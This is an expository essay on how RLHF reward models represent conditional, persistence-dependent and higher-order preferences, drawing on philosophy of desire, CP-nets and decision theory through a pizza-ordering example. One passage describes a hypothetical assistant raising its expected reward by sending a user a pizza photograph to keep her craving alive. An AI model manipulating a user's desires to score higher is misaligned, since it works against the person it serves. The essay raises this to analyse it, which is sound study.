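# Representing conditional and higher-order preferences in learned reward models

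## What does a reward model learn, and which kinds of wanting can it confuse?

A reward model is a function, learned from human judgements, that scores the outputs or actions of an AI system. Developers use the scores to train the system or to select among its outputs. The technique is most useful where people can recognise good behaviour but nobody can write down a formula for it, as with a clear summary or a robot's backflip. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most of that feedback consists of choices between two options, and the same choice can come from different kinds of wanting. People want some things only in certain circumstances, some only while the desire lasts, and some regardless of how they may later feel. They also sometimes wish that they wanted something else.

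### From choices to a score

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the modern form of the method, training simulated robots and programs that played Atari games without showing them the true score. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and the robot or program trained to maximise what the network predicted. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback was enough for most tasks.

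*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes a standard three-stage pipeline for language models. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good answers that people have written. Next, they ask people to compare pairs of answers, and they fit a reward model r(x, y) to the comparisons, where x is the prompt and y is an answer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. Each comparison record contains a prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on chatbots, in which someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One chatbot answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking recent sources, and the person prefers that answer.

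The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any difference into a probability. A difference of zero gives one half, and a large positive difference gives a probability near one. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

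Suppose that a half-trained reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the model assigns a probability of σ(1.5), or about 82%, to the person's actual choice. The penalty for this record is −log 0.82, or about 0.20. If the person had picked the Zuma answer, the penalty would have been −log 0.18, or about 1.70. Fitting the model means adjusting its parameters to minimize the total penalty over all records. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. To correct for human error, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This lowers 0.82 to 0.79 and stops the prediction from ever reaching certainty.

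Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would have given the same 0.82. Only differences matter, and since both answers belong to one prompt, any amount that depends on the prompt alone drops out of the formula. Comparisons of this sort therefore fix nothing about which of two situations a person would rather be in. (The clips that Christiano and colleagues used generally began from different states, so their comparisons did reach across situations.)

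Liu and colleagues give the usual objective for the last stage as the average reward minus a penalty, τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the system's distribution of answers has moved from that of the model it started as. A larger τ keeps the two distributions closer. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is imperfect, and a system under strong optimisation will drift towards answers that exploit the reward model's errors.

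Practice has since become more varied. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) still describes a Bradley–Terry reward model that outputs a single number, built on a language model with 72 billion parameters. For tasks whose results are hard to check, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces that design with a generative reward model, a language model that reasons in words before giving a verdict, guided here by a rubric. A rubric is a list of explicit criteria, so it might seem to supply the reason for a choice, which the choice alone leaves out.

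Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested that hope in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*. They trained a generative reward model by reinforcement learning with only the final choice as its target. The model got better at predicting which answer people preferred, with accuracy rising from 72.75% to 74.93%, but worse at judging the individual criteria behind that preference, where accuracy fell from 58.62% to 54.28%. When they also supervised the choice of criteria and the judgement on each one, the two figures reached 76.68% and 65.75%. A language model had arranged people's comments into the reference judgements, so the exact numbers deserve some caution, but the fact that the two accuracies moved in opposite directions under choice-only training matters more than the size of the changes.

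### States, actions and policies

A preference about dinner plays out over several hours, and the standard model for decisions over time is the Markov decision process. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, write it as ⟨S, A, T, R⟩. S is the set of states, or possible situations at one moment, and A is the set of actions open to the system. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The goal is a policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, and many versions discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For a chatbot, the prompt is the state and the whole answer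 is the action, and many RLHF methods simplify further by treating each prompt as independent of the others.

The reward, too, depends only on the state and the step taken from it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that such a reward can express a wish such as keeping a promise only if the state includes the relevant history. If the state at seven o'clock contains no trace of what someone asked for at five, the reward at seven can't depend on the request.

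### Five things Ana might want

At 5 pm on a Tuesday, Ana tells her AI assistant to order a pizza for 7 pm. The assistant offers two plans, ordering the pizza or leaving dinner to her, and she picks the pizza. The log records her choice as one comparison, but at least five different wants could explain it.

Ana may want pizza only if she has to work late. This is a circumstance-conditional preference, one that depends on some fact about the world. If her six o'clock meeting is called off, she will cook, and the assistant should cancel the order even though she likes pizza as much as before.

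Or Ana may want the pizza only if she still feels like it at seven. Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, called such desires "conditional on their own persistence". His example is someone who wants to swim when the moon rises, but only if they still want to by then. On this reading, the meeting is irrelevant. The assistant should cancel if Ana no longer wants pizza, and it may have to ask her.

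Perhaps Ana wants her daughter to eat by seven, however Ana herself feels by then. This desire is unconditional because she wants this whatever the circumstances and whether or not the desire lasts. In a similar case from Parfit, a traveller comes to hope that a stranger on a train will succeed in life, knowing that the hope will soon fade. If Ana lost her appetite, that would be no reason to cancel. If the pizzeria closed early, the assistant should find her daughter another meal.

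Ana may also want pizza now and wish that she did not want takeaway on weeknights. The wish is a higher-order preference, a preference about which preferences to have or act on. It need not rule out tonight's order, but it is a reason against an assistant offering her a discount code next Tuesday, since that would encourage a desire she would rather not have.

Finally, she may mean only tonight. A momentary request applies only to the present occasion, whereas a standing preference applies to future occasions until the person withdraws it. An assistant that orders a pizza the following Tuesday without being asked has made an error of over-application, acting on a preference outside the context in which she meant it to hold.

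These wants can combine. Ana might mean her request to apply only tonight and only if she works late, because how many occasions a request covers is separate from what must be true on each one.

An example with invented numbers shows why the five wants cannot be told apart from the log. Suppose a pizza Ana has a use for is worth 2 more to her than no pizza, and an unwanted one is worth 3 less. At five o'clock she thinks it 90% likely that she will work late and, separately, 90% likely that she will still fancy pizza at seven. For the three wants that don't depend on either chance, suppose tonight's pizza is worth 1.5. The gap in the table is the value of ordering or keeping the pizza minus the value of going without.

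| What Ana wants | Gap at five o'clock | A later situation | Gap then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza if she works late | 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5 | The meeting is off | −3 |
| Pizza if she still fancies it | 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5 | Her appetite for it has gone | −3 |
| Her daughter fed by seven | 1.5 | Her appetite for it has gone | 1.5 |
| Pizza, and a wish not to want takeaway | 1.5 | Next Tuesday, the craving is back | 1.5, though she would rather not have the craving |
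| Pizza tonight only | 1.5 | Next Tuesday, she has asked for nothing | −3 |

Every row gives the same gap at five, so each gives a probability of 0.82 that she picks the pizza and a penalty of 0.20. A reward model that fits any one of the rows therefore fits the record as well as the others. The higher-order row is unusual because even the later choice between dinners is the same as it would be without the wish. Ana's wish is a preference between two versions of her evening, one with the craving and one without it, and the part of the reward that depends only on the situation cancels when both options share a prompt.

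The arithmetic assumes that people choose by what they expect to follow. Van Roy (2025) says they often do in his lecture notes, *Reward Learning*, and describes what can happen when a reward model doesn't account for this. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. People compared clips of play, developers fitted a reward to their choices, and the resulting policy stalled at the top of the ladder. Van Roy thinks this happened because the fitted reward treated a means as an end. A person may favour a clip that moves towards the goal because of what comes next, while the model assigns reward to the position itself. An assistant would make the same mistake if it learned to value pizza from a mother who wanted her child to be fed.

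More records, from evenings when the meeting was cancelled or the craving had passed, would rule out some of the interpretations. But they would also come from different contexts, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that standard reward learning can fail when preferences differ across contexts or groups.

### Can a reward hold the difference, and does that help?

Ana's order raises two questions that are easy to confuse: whether a reward can represent the difference between the five wants, and whether a reward that does so keeps the assistant from misreading her.

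Whether a reward model can represent a conditional preference depends largely on what the state contains. A developer can record a cancelled meeting by adding the calendar to the state, but the assistant has to infer mental facts such as Ana's appetite at seven. Van Roy notes that people may also be judging a state that they track in their own heads, so a learner must work out both what that state is and how much they value it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that current practice mostly avoids this problem. The judgements people give in RLHF answer narrow questions, such as how well a response follows its instructions, and the resulting models are unlikely to generalise beyond the context of those judgements.

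A developer can add context to the reward, where context means whatever a preference depends on besides the options compared. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider a reward R(s, c), in which c is the current context, and argue that a system that adds up such rewards across contexts has an incentive to bring about the contexts with the highest rewards. Suppose Ana's assistant gets a reward of 2 for a pizza that arrives while she still wants it, and 0 for an order cancelled in time. This reward includes her condition exactly as she meant it, but the assistant can still raise its expected score by sending her a photograph of a pizza at half past six to keep her wanting one. This problem applies to systems that can plan across contexts, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that context-sensitive rewards may be adequate for more bounded systems.

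Carroll and colleagues raise a difficulty that remains even when the assistant does nothing to influence anyone. In their example, Alice, who has health problems, tells her assistant to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that instruction and help her order some. Even if the state records both instructions and everything about Alice's mind at both times, somebody still has to decide whether the reward should follow the earlier Alice or the later one.

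## What makes a desire conditional, and what happens when the condition fails?

Some desires are conditional on their own persistence. Ana may want pizza at seven only if she still wants it then, but she may want her daughter fed regardless of how she herself feels. Parfit drew this distinction while asking whether people have any reason to fulfil desires they have lost. If someone wants to swim at moonrise only if they still feel like it then, everyone can ignore the wish once it has passed. A traveller's hope that a stranger will succeed does not depend on lasting, so its fading does not settle whether it still counts.

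Parfit noticed that with many conditional desires, we expect fulfilment to please us or non-fulfilment to upset us, and neither would happen once the desire had gone. Desires about what happens after one's death are the clearest cases of desires that don't depend on their own persistence. Someone who thinks death is the end can't want their estate to go to charity only if they still want it to at the time, since they expect to want nothing by then. To test a desire he might lose while still alive, Parfit imagined spending fifty years trying to save Venice, asked himself whether he wanted the city saved even if he later stopped caring about it, and answered yes.

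It is harder to say what sort of thing a conditional desire is. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* describes desire as a state of mind that commonly affects how a person acts, feels and thinks. If Nora desires tea, she will typically make some, and she will feel the urge for it if she can't have it right away. This description covers what a desire does, but not what has to happen for Nora to get what she wants. The usual account of that has difficulty with the example of swimming at moonrise.

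### One desire, one proposition

*Desire and Satisfaction* (Shaw, 2020) sets out the standard view, on which a desire is a relation between a person and a proposition, which is either true or false. The desire is satisfied if and only if the proposition is true; otherwise it is frustrated. For example, Nora's desire to have tea is satisfied if she has tea and frustrated if she doesn't.

The philosophers Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley attacked this view in their 2008 article *Desires*. In Shaw's reconstruction of their argument, Tom wants to eat and then loses the wish, but eats anyway so as not to offend his host. The argument then runs:

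1. On the standard view, Tom's desire to eat is satisfied if and only if he eats.
2. Tom eats.
3. So Tom's desire is satisfied.
4. But it is surely wrong to say that the meal satisfied a desire he had already lost.

Now suppose Tom loses the wish and goes to bed without eating. The standard view implies that his desire is frustrated, which seems wrong too, because by bedtime he isn't missing anything he wants. If every proposition is either true or false, then on the standard view every desire is either satisfied or frustrated.

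### Moving the condition into the content

Perhaps "that Tom eats" misdescribes what Tom wants because it leaves out his condition. Stephen Schiffer in 1976 and Ingmar Persson in 2005 were among those who held that the desire has a conditional proposition as its content, roughly that Tom eats if he still wants to. Shaw mentions a separate reason for the content to refer to the desire itself. A proposition with a fixed truth value must specify a time, but Tom's desire is neither to eat at a particular time nor merely to eat at some time or other. Content that refers to the desire, such as that Tom eats so long as he still has this very desire, would supply the time.

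McDaniel and Bradley produced counterexamples to many accounts of this type, as did Shieva Kleinschmidt in an unpublished paper. Going through the four things that can happen to Tom shows the basic difficulty.

| What Tom wants | Still wants to, eats | Still wants to, doesn't eat | Wish gone, eats | Wish gone, doesn't eat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That he eats | satisfied | frustrated | satisfied | frustrated |
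| That, if he still wants to, he eats | satisfied | frustrated | satisfied | satisfied |
| That he still wants to and he eats | satisfied | frustrated | frustrated | frustrated |
| That he eats, on condition that he still wants to | satisfied | frustrated | cancelled | cancelled |

In elementary logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. If Tom's desire had such a statement as its content, he could satisfy it by taking a pill that removed his wish to eat. Shaw, drawing on Robert Gordon and William Lycan, observes that we would not call a desire to eat satisfied in that case.

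Replacing "if" with "and" produces the opposite fault. Tom's loss of appetite would then frustrate his desire, and he would have a reason to keep himself hungry. Richard Chappell (2009), in *Structures of Dynamic Desire*, illustrates the difference with someone who wants to try an exotic fruit, expecting it to taste good. If they want to eat the fruit and for it to taste good, a bland fruit thwarts the desire, but if they want to eat it on condition that it tastes good, a bland fruit cancels the desire, so they have lost nothing they wanted.

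The same problem arises for desires stated without the word "if". Lennertz (2021), in *Quantificational Attitudes*, considers a desire to get rabies shots for each bite from an infected bat. Written as one proposition, this becomes "for every such bite, I get the shots", which is automatically true of somebody who is never bitten. It is also false of somebody who gets shots for two bites out of three, although that person got what they wanted twice. Lennertz argues that the case against conditional contents applies here too. A standing request for pizza on every evening that Ana works late has the same form.

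One other way to keep the single proposition is to allow that some propositions are neither true nor false, an idea for which Shaw cites Dorothy Edgington's work on conditionals. If "Tom eats if he still wants to" has no truth value once he no longer wants to eat, the content of the desire explains why it is neither satisfied nor frustrated. McDaniel, Bradley and Shaw all set this approach aside.

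### An object and a condition

McDaniel and Bradley left the content simple and added a second proposition. On their account, as Chappell (2008) explains in *Desires with Presuppositions*, a desire relates a person to an object and to a condition. If we write D(S, p, q) for "S desires p on condition q", there are three possibilities:

- if q and p are both true, the desire is satisfied;
- if q is true and p is false, it is frustrated;
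- if q is false, it is cancelled, whatever happens to p.

An unconditional desire fits the same pattern, with a trivial truth for q that can never fail.

McDaniel and Bradley compare conditional desires to conditional bets. If the condition isn't met, the bet is off and nobody wins or loses. They also draw on P. F. Strawson's remark that, since France has no king, the question of whether "the king of France is wise" is true does not arise. Similarly, a child may want Santa to have a nice Christmas. Because Santa doesn't exist, nothing could satisfy or frustrate this desire, but it may be as strong as ever. A desire can therefore be cancelled while the person still has it, which will matter for Shaw's reply.

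The case that started the argument is awkward because the condition is the desire itself. Tom wants to eat on condition that he still has a certain desire. That desire can't be an unconditional desire to eat, because he never had one, so it has to be his conditional desire, D(Tom, he eats, q), where q is the proposition that Tom still has D(Tom, he eats, q). Writing q out in full would never end, because each version contains q again. McDaniel and Bradley recognise the problem and propose a more elaborate condition to deal with it, and Shaw counts the extra complexity against them. A condition that referred to "this very desire" would at least avoid the endless expansion. But contents of the kind Schiffer proposed refer to themselves in the same way, so the circularity gives neither side much of an advantage.

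Conditions can also concern what is likely. Lennertz (2021), in *Probabilistic Antecedents and Conditional Attitudes*, asks what it is to intend to go to a baseball game if it is likely that Kershaw pitches. On a natural view of what "it is likely that" means, this attitude seems different from an ordinary conditional one. The two also differ in practice. If Kershaw was likely to pitch when the fan set off but then hurt his arm while warming up, the fan's condition was still met. Similarly, when Ana orders at five, she may want pizza if she works late, or she may want it if it looks likely at five that she will. If the meeting that would have kept her late is called off at six, her desire is canceled under the first condition but not the second.

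### Desires that only look conditional

A theory that allows for conditional desires can lead people to treat too many desires as conditional. McDaniel and Bradley suggested that ordinary desires, such as wanting Bob to be happy, are conditional on the outcome not having terrible consequences, such as a billion deaths. Chappell disagrees. He would still want Bob to be happy in that case and would be sorry if he weren't, but he wants to avoid a billion deaths even more, so the deaths outweigh his desire without cancelling it. Bradley accepted in a reply to the post that this was the better description.

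Someone in Chappell's class proposed another example, a desire for tea on condition that there is sugar. Chappell thinks this is more plausibly an unconditional desire for tea and sugar, which a lack of sugar thwarts. His test is whether going without the object is in some sense bad from the point of view of the person who desires it. He also considers wanting ice cream later "if I still feel like it". He imagines asking his earlier self whether he wants the ice cream even if he no longer feels like it, and the answer is no. Parfit asked himself the same question about Venice and answered yes.

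A desire may also depend on a belief without being conditional on it. In *Structures of Dynamic Desire*, Chappell discusses someone who wants a peach because they expect no more peaches for months. They eat it, and days later discover that peaches are plentiful. Chappell thinks they got what they wanted, although they might not have wanted it so much had they known. If the desire had been conditional on a shortage, the discovery would mean that it had been cancelled. Brandon, the commenter who raised the example, was less sure, because the person might have got the peach but missed the objective, which was to have the last one for a while. Chappell points out that in either case the person would stop wanting the peach if they learned the truth beforehand, so the loss of the desire does not show whether it was conditional.

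The philosopher Elizabeth Harman suggested that many apparently conditional desires are unconditional ones that the person has not thought through. For example, a child who wants to be a fireman when he grows up assumes he will still want to, but doesn't make that a condition of his desire. Chappell replies in *theorizing about desire* (2008) that treating the desire as conditional lets us explain why the grown man is no worse off for working in an office. He asks what Harman's alternative explains, and grants only that it might better fit ordinary intuitions or ways of talking.

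How strong this reply is depends on what a theory of desire is for. Chappell is mainly interested in which desires matter to a person's welfare, and for that purpose his answer is a good one. As psychology it is weaker. The test question assumes that the person already has an answer, whereas a five-year-old may never have considered that he might change. If he then says "of course not", he may be adding a condition and not reporting one. (Parfit has a similar example of a child who wants to be a poet, and does not treat that desire as conditional.)

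A conditional desire is also more than a preference between outcomes, though Chappell found it difficult to say how much more. If you were stuck with a craving for chocolate, you would rather eat some than not. It doesn't follow that you now have any desire for chocolate, even a conditional one. Bradley answered that a desire is "warmer", with a pull like that of an urge, whereas preferences can result from urges, aversions, value judgements and much else. Another comment under the post points out that the preference leaves out how either outcome compares with having no craving and no chocolate. Perhaps somebody with a conditional desire would rather have it satisfied than cancelled, but Ana's choice between two dinners when she is already hungry could not show this.

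### Three senses of "satisfied"

Shaw argues that Tom's case doesn't require a third status, because the argument about him changes the meaning of "satisfied" partway through. The phrase "Tom's desire" can refer to what Tom wants, as when someone calls his desire unattainable, or to his state of wanting it, as when someone calls it intense.

When the phrase refers to what Tom wants, "satisfied" can only mean that the proposition is true. When it refers to his state of mind, "satisfied" can mean either that the state has a true content, as a true belief does, or that it has ended in the normal way for desires of its kind, as a desire to eat ends through eating.

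Shaw uses "normal" to mean biologically normal, not statistically common. The desire to eat has to end because food sets off the mechanisms that make people feel full. A pill that erases the desire therefore doesn't satisfy it, and neither does a punch in the stomach, which was Wittgenstein's example against a view he found in Bertrand Russell. On that view, a desire is for whatever ends it, so someone who loses his appetite to a punch must have wanted the punch all along. Shaw thinks it plausible that a desire that ends normally also has a true content, but the content can be true without the desire ending normally. For example, a person with an insatiable desire to eat may be eating, which makes the content true, and still want to eat.

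On the evening when Tom eats to please his host, his desire was satisfied if "satisfied" means that what he wanted came true, and it is no longer wrong to say so. If the word means that eating ended his desire, it was not satisfied, because the desire had gone before the meal. McDaniel and Bradley's contradiction appears only if one uses the first meaning to derive the conclusion and the second to reject it.

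The remaining sense of "satisfied" applies to a state of mind whose content is true. Shaw tests it on Tom's desire that David Bowie's "Heroes" be played at Alice's funeral. Tom loses the desire when he learns that Alice hated Bowie, and the song is then played by accident. Shaw thinks that once we have stipulated that Tom's state of mind no longer exists, we can only take the question of whether his desire was satisfied to be about the proposition that the song is played. That proposition is true, so again it isn't clearly wrong to say that the desire was satisfied.

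The evening when Tom goes to bed without eating, no longer hungry for anything, is harder for Shaw. Tom did not get what he had wanted, and eating did not end his desire, so the desire was unsatisfied in both senses. Shaw accepts this and concludes that, if "frustrated" just means "not satisfied", McDaniel and Bradley are wrong to deny that Tom's desire was frustrated. Separating the two senses resolves the conflict about the meal, but here one has to give up the intuition that Tom's desire was not frustrated. Shaw adds that "frustrated" might mean something narrower, for instance that Tom felt frustrated or gave up trying. Defenders of the standard view could then say "unsatisfied" instead without weakening their position. This settles which word to use, but the intuition may have been that not eating did not make Tom's evening any worse.

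Shaw proposes that a desire is conditional on its own persistence if, once it has ended, it no longer gives anyone a reason to bring about its object. It isn't enough to say that Tom wants to eat only so long as he has the desire, because everything people desire is desired only so long as somebody desires it. Nobody has a reason to get a person into the sea at moonrise merely because they wanted a swim that afternoon. But if Alice had wanted Bowie played at her funeral, her executor would have some reason to play him, although she no longer wants anything. Shaw does not try to explain why some desires still give people reasons after they have ended.

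Philosophers disagree about whether a desire someone no longer holds still gives any reason to satisfy it, at least where the reason is supposed to be the person's own good. Bruckner, in *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being*, argues that satisfying such a desire does affect how well the person's life goes. *past desires and well being*, a University of Oxford talk, argues that it does not, even if the desire was not conditional on lasting. Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, doubts Parfit's argument that we have no reason to fulfil desires we have stopped caring about. If no past desire affects a living person's good, Shaw's distinction between the two kinds of desire has to rest on other reasons, such as the executor's.

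Shaw concludes only that wishes like Tom's do not force anyone to accept cancelled desires, and allows that McDaniel and Bradley's theory may be justified if it solves other puzzles. Jerzak (2018), in *Paradoxical Desires*, argues from a paradoxical combination of desires that some are neither determinately satisfied nor frustrated, which is something like a third status. This supports giving up the two-way division, but the third status comes from the paradox rather than from a failed condition.

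### A third value or an expiry rule

On McDaniel and Bradley's theory, a record of Ana's desire needs an object, a condition and a status of fulfilled, thwarted or cancelled, along with a way to rank "cancelled" against the other two. Chappell thinks the obvious choice for a utilitarian is to count fulfilled desires as good, thwarted ones as bad and cancelled ones as neither, but turning that into numerical rewards takes further work. On Shaw's account, the record can keep a single proposition that is true or false, as long as it includes a rule for whether the desire still gives a reason once Ana no longer has it.

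If Ana has lost her appetite by seven, both approaches imply that she should forget a pizza she wanted only while the wish lasted. If she wanted her daughter fed regardless, both allow that the reason remains. The approaches differ when the meeting is called off. Ana likes pizza as much as before, so her desire has not expired and Shaw's rule does not apply. McDaniel and Bradley's theory covers the case without any change, because a condition can concern a scheduled event as well as an appetite.

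The two accounts also give different answers when Ana foresees the change. Suppose that at five she wants pizza but knows from experience that the desire will be gone by seven. On McDaniel and Bradley's theory, the condition will almost certainly fail, so there is little point in ordering. Shaw's rule concerns only past desires, and at five Ana still has hers. Read literally, the rule leaves her with a reason to order a pizza she won't want when it arrives. One could add that such a desire gives a reason only for pizza that arrives while the desire lasts, but that reintroduces the condition as part of the reason.

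## How can a preference that depends on circumstances be written down?

Ana wants pizza if she works late. This is the easiest of her conditional wants to write down because it depends on her calendar, not on whether she still wants pizza at seven. In *The Nature and Classes of Prescriptive Judgments* (1967), the economist Amartya Sen called a value judgement basic for someone if they mean it to apply in all conceivable circumstances, and non-basic otherwise. "Pizza beats cooking tonight" is non-basic for Ana because she would take it back if she heard that her meeting was off.

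A developer can try to turn a conditional preference into a basic judgement, one that holds in every circumstance, by writing the condition into it. For example, Ana prefers pizza to cooking on nights when she works late. But that would no longer hold if her office started serving dinner, and the developer would have to add another clause. Nobody can consider every conceivable circumstance, so a person who thinks a judgement is basic may not have met the case that would change their mind. Ways of writing down conditional preferences differ mainly in how they store these clauses and what they assume about circumstances nobody mentioned.

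### The circumstance as an input

The simplest method gives the reward model one more input, c, for the circumstance. In the earlier example, pizza scores 2 if Ana works late and −3 if she is home, and going without scores 0 either way. If p is the probability that she works late, the expected score for ordering is 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3. The assistant should order when p is above 60%.

The reward needs a term that depends on the dinner y and the circumstance c together. If a developer writes the reward as u(y) + v(c), one score for the dinner plus another for the evening, v(c) cancels when Ana compares two dinners on the same evening, as does any term that depends only on the prompt. The model then predicts the same choice whether she is late or home. With a joint term, the gap between pizza and no pizza could be −3 + 5 × late, where "late" is 1 or 0. Pizza then scores 2 points higher than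 no pizza when Ana is late and 3 points lower when she is home.

Leaving out c makes the reward model wrong about the less common circumstance. Suppose Ana works late on 90% of evenings and knows which sort of evening it is when she chooses. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, she picks pizza on 88% of late evenings and 5% of evenings at home, or about 80% overall. A reward model with no input for the circumstance fits these choices best with a single gap of about 1.4. It therefore predicts an 80% chance of pizza every night, including nights at home, when the actual rate is 5%. More data of the same kind would make the estimate of the gap more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

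A trained model may still fail to use a context that developers supply, which is a matter for experiments.

### All else being equal

Few people could say that an unwanted pizza is worth −3 to them. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2004) presents a representation for people who can give only rankings, using statements that hold "all else being equal". The paper takes an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife that a round table would be better than a square one. He meant that a round table would be better than a square one of similar height, wood, finish and price, not that any round table would be better than any square one.

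In a conditional preference network, or CP-net, the person names each variable's "parents", the other variables that can affect how they rank its values. They then fill in a table that ranks the variable's values for each combination of the parents' values. If the table puts pizza above cooking when Ana is late, then whenever two outcomes in which she is late differ only in dinner, the one with pizza is better. With ten yes/no variables and at most two parents for each, the tables need at most 40 rows in total, while a full ranking would have to order 1,024 outcomes.

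Ana's dinner can be drawn as a chain, evening → dinner → drink.

| Variable | Parent | Ana's ranking, all else being equal |
|---|---|---|
| Evening | none | home over late |
| Dinner | evening | if home, cooking over pizza; if late, pizza over cooking |
| Drink | dinner | with cooking, wine over beer; with pizza, beer over wine |

If we leave out the drink, changing one variable at a time gives three comparisons: home with cooking beats home with pizza, home with pizza beats late with pizza, and late with pizza beats late with cooking. Together they rank all four outcomes. The ranking also implies something Ana never said, that she prefers an evening at home with the wrong dinner to a late one with the right dinner. Boutilier and colleagues found the same thing in their soup and wine example, and remark that a parent variable's ranking always takes priority over a child's.

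With the drink included there are eight outcomes, and single changes put them in this order, from best to worst:

1. home, cooking, wine
2. home, cooking, beer
3. home, pizza, beer
4. home, pizza, wine; and late, pizza, beer (unranked against each other)
5. late, pizza, wine
6. late, cooking, wine
7. late, cooking, beer

The two outcomes on the fourth line differ in both evening and drink, and no series of single improvements leads from one to the other. In the first, Ana is home but has the wrong dinner and the wrong drink to go with it. In the second, the dinner and drink suit a late evening, but she would rather not have had one. Her statements determine which outcome she prefers for 27 of the 28 pairs, but not for this one.

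An assistant can find the best outcome in time proportional to the number of variables. It fixes what it knows, say that Ana is late, then works down the chain, choosing the best value of each variable given its parents, here pizza and then beer. Comparing two arbitrary outcomes is much harder. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) reports that this comparison is NP-hard even for networks without cycles, so no known method is fast in every case. *More-or-Less CP-Networks* (2012) reports that it is NP-complete for one restricted class of networks with two-valued variables, although some other special cases are tractable.

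The chain began with Ana preferring to be home, and the network works only if she has some preference between being home and being late. If she doesn't care either way, her statements become contradictory. Late with pizza beats late with cooking, which ties with home with cooking, which beats home with pizza, which ties with late with pizza. This ends where it started, so no ranking fits. Boutilier and colleagues suggest merging the two variables into one or allowing a cycle in the network. The contradiction is a serious problem for preferences that depend on circumstances, because people often have no view about the circumstance itself. An assistant can avoid it by treating the evening as given and ranking only the dinners, which is how the extra input c works.

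CP-nets also leave out risk, a deliberate choice by Boutilier and colleagues. At five o'clock, Ana's assistant has to decide whether a 70% chance of a late meeting justifies ordering pizza. It can't decide just from knowing that she prefers pizza if she is late and cooking if she is home. It also needs numbers like the 2 and the −3.

Learning a CP-net from choices is easiest when the two options differ in one variable, since each choice then fills in one row of a table. Finding a variable's parents takes more work. To establish that dinner depends only on the evening, Ana would have to choose between pizza and cooking under every combination of the other variables, which means 512 combinations if there are nine other yes/no variables. When the options differ in several variables, checking whether a candidate network predicts the choice requires solving the NP-hard comparison problem. Checking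 only that the network doesn't contradict the choice requires the same test with the options swapped. The Bradley–Terry model treats a careless choice as an unlikely event, but a CP-net can't account for one without a separate theory of error.

### Desirability on a supposition

Decision theory offers a way to keep the numbers. In Richard Jeffrey's version of the theory, the desirability V of a proposition A is an average over the ways in which A could be true:

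V(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | A) × V(A and Sᵢ),

where the Sᵢ are possibilities of which exactly one holds. Ana's calculation at five o'clock, which came to 1.5, has this form: A is "Ana orders pizza", and the possibilities are that she works late or goes home.

Richard Bradley (not the Ben Bradley who wrote about cancelled desires) extends the theory in *Conditional desirability* (1999) to cover how much someone desires A on the supposition that B:

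V(A | B) = V(A and B) − V(B).

He reasons that learning both A and B amounts to learning B and then A, so the value of the joint news should be the value of B plus the value of A given B. The separate values of A and B cannot be added, because B may change how likely A is or how much A matters.

Suppose that on a late evening pizza is worth 2 and no pizza 0, and that Ana thinks she has a one-half chance of getting pizza. Then V(late) = 1, so given that she is late, the desirability of pizza is 2 − 1 = 1 and that of no pizza is 0 − 1 = −1. If working late also ruins her mood and lowers all of these values by 10, the subtraction cancels the change. Ana's conditional desire for pizza is therefore the same whether she hates working late or doesn't care about it, which avoids the contradiction that arose with the CP-net.

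Bradley also distinguishes a conditional attitude from a prediction of what someone would want on learning that the condition holds. What Ana wants on the supposition that she works late is part of what she wants now. If she then learned that she had to stay, she might be so annoyed that she lost her appetite, but that would not show that her attitude at five had been any different. An assistant trained to predict her reactions would model something other than the preference she had when she gave the order.

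Decision theorists dispute one consequence of the formula. If A and B are the same proposition, V(B | B) = V(B) − V(B) = 0, so nothing is desirable or undesirable on the supposition that it is true. Jeffrey accepted the corresponding claim about belief, that "one who believes that a proposition is true cannot desire that it be true". Bradley and Orri Stefánsson defend it in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015). They point out that if you are nearly certain to survive the day, hearing that you will is hardly exciting, while hearing that you won't would be devastating. They also note that people pay nothing to bring about what they know is already the case.

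Some decision theorists, however, think it more plausible and more theoretically useful to let events stay desirable or undesirable once they are known or supposed. Ana can know that her daughter has eaten and still think it a good thing. If Bradley's measure is read as a measure of what is good for Ana, it cannot represent that judgment.

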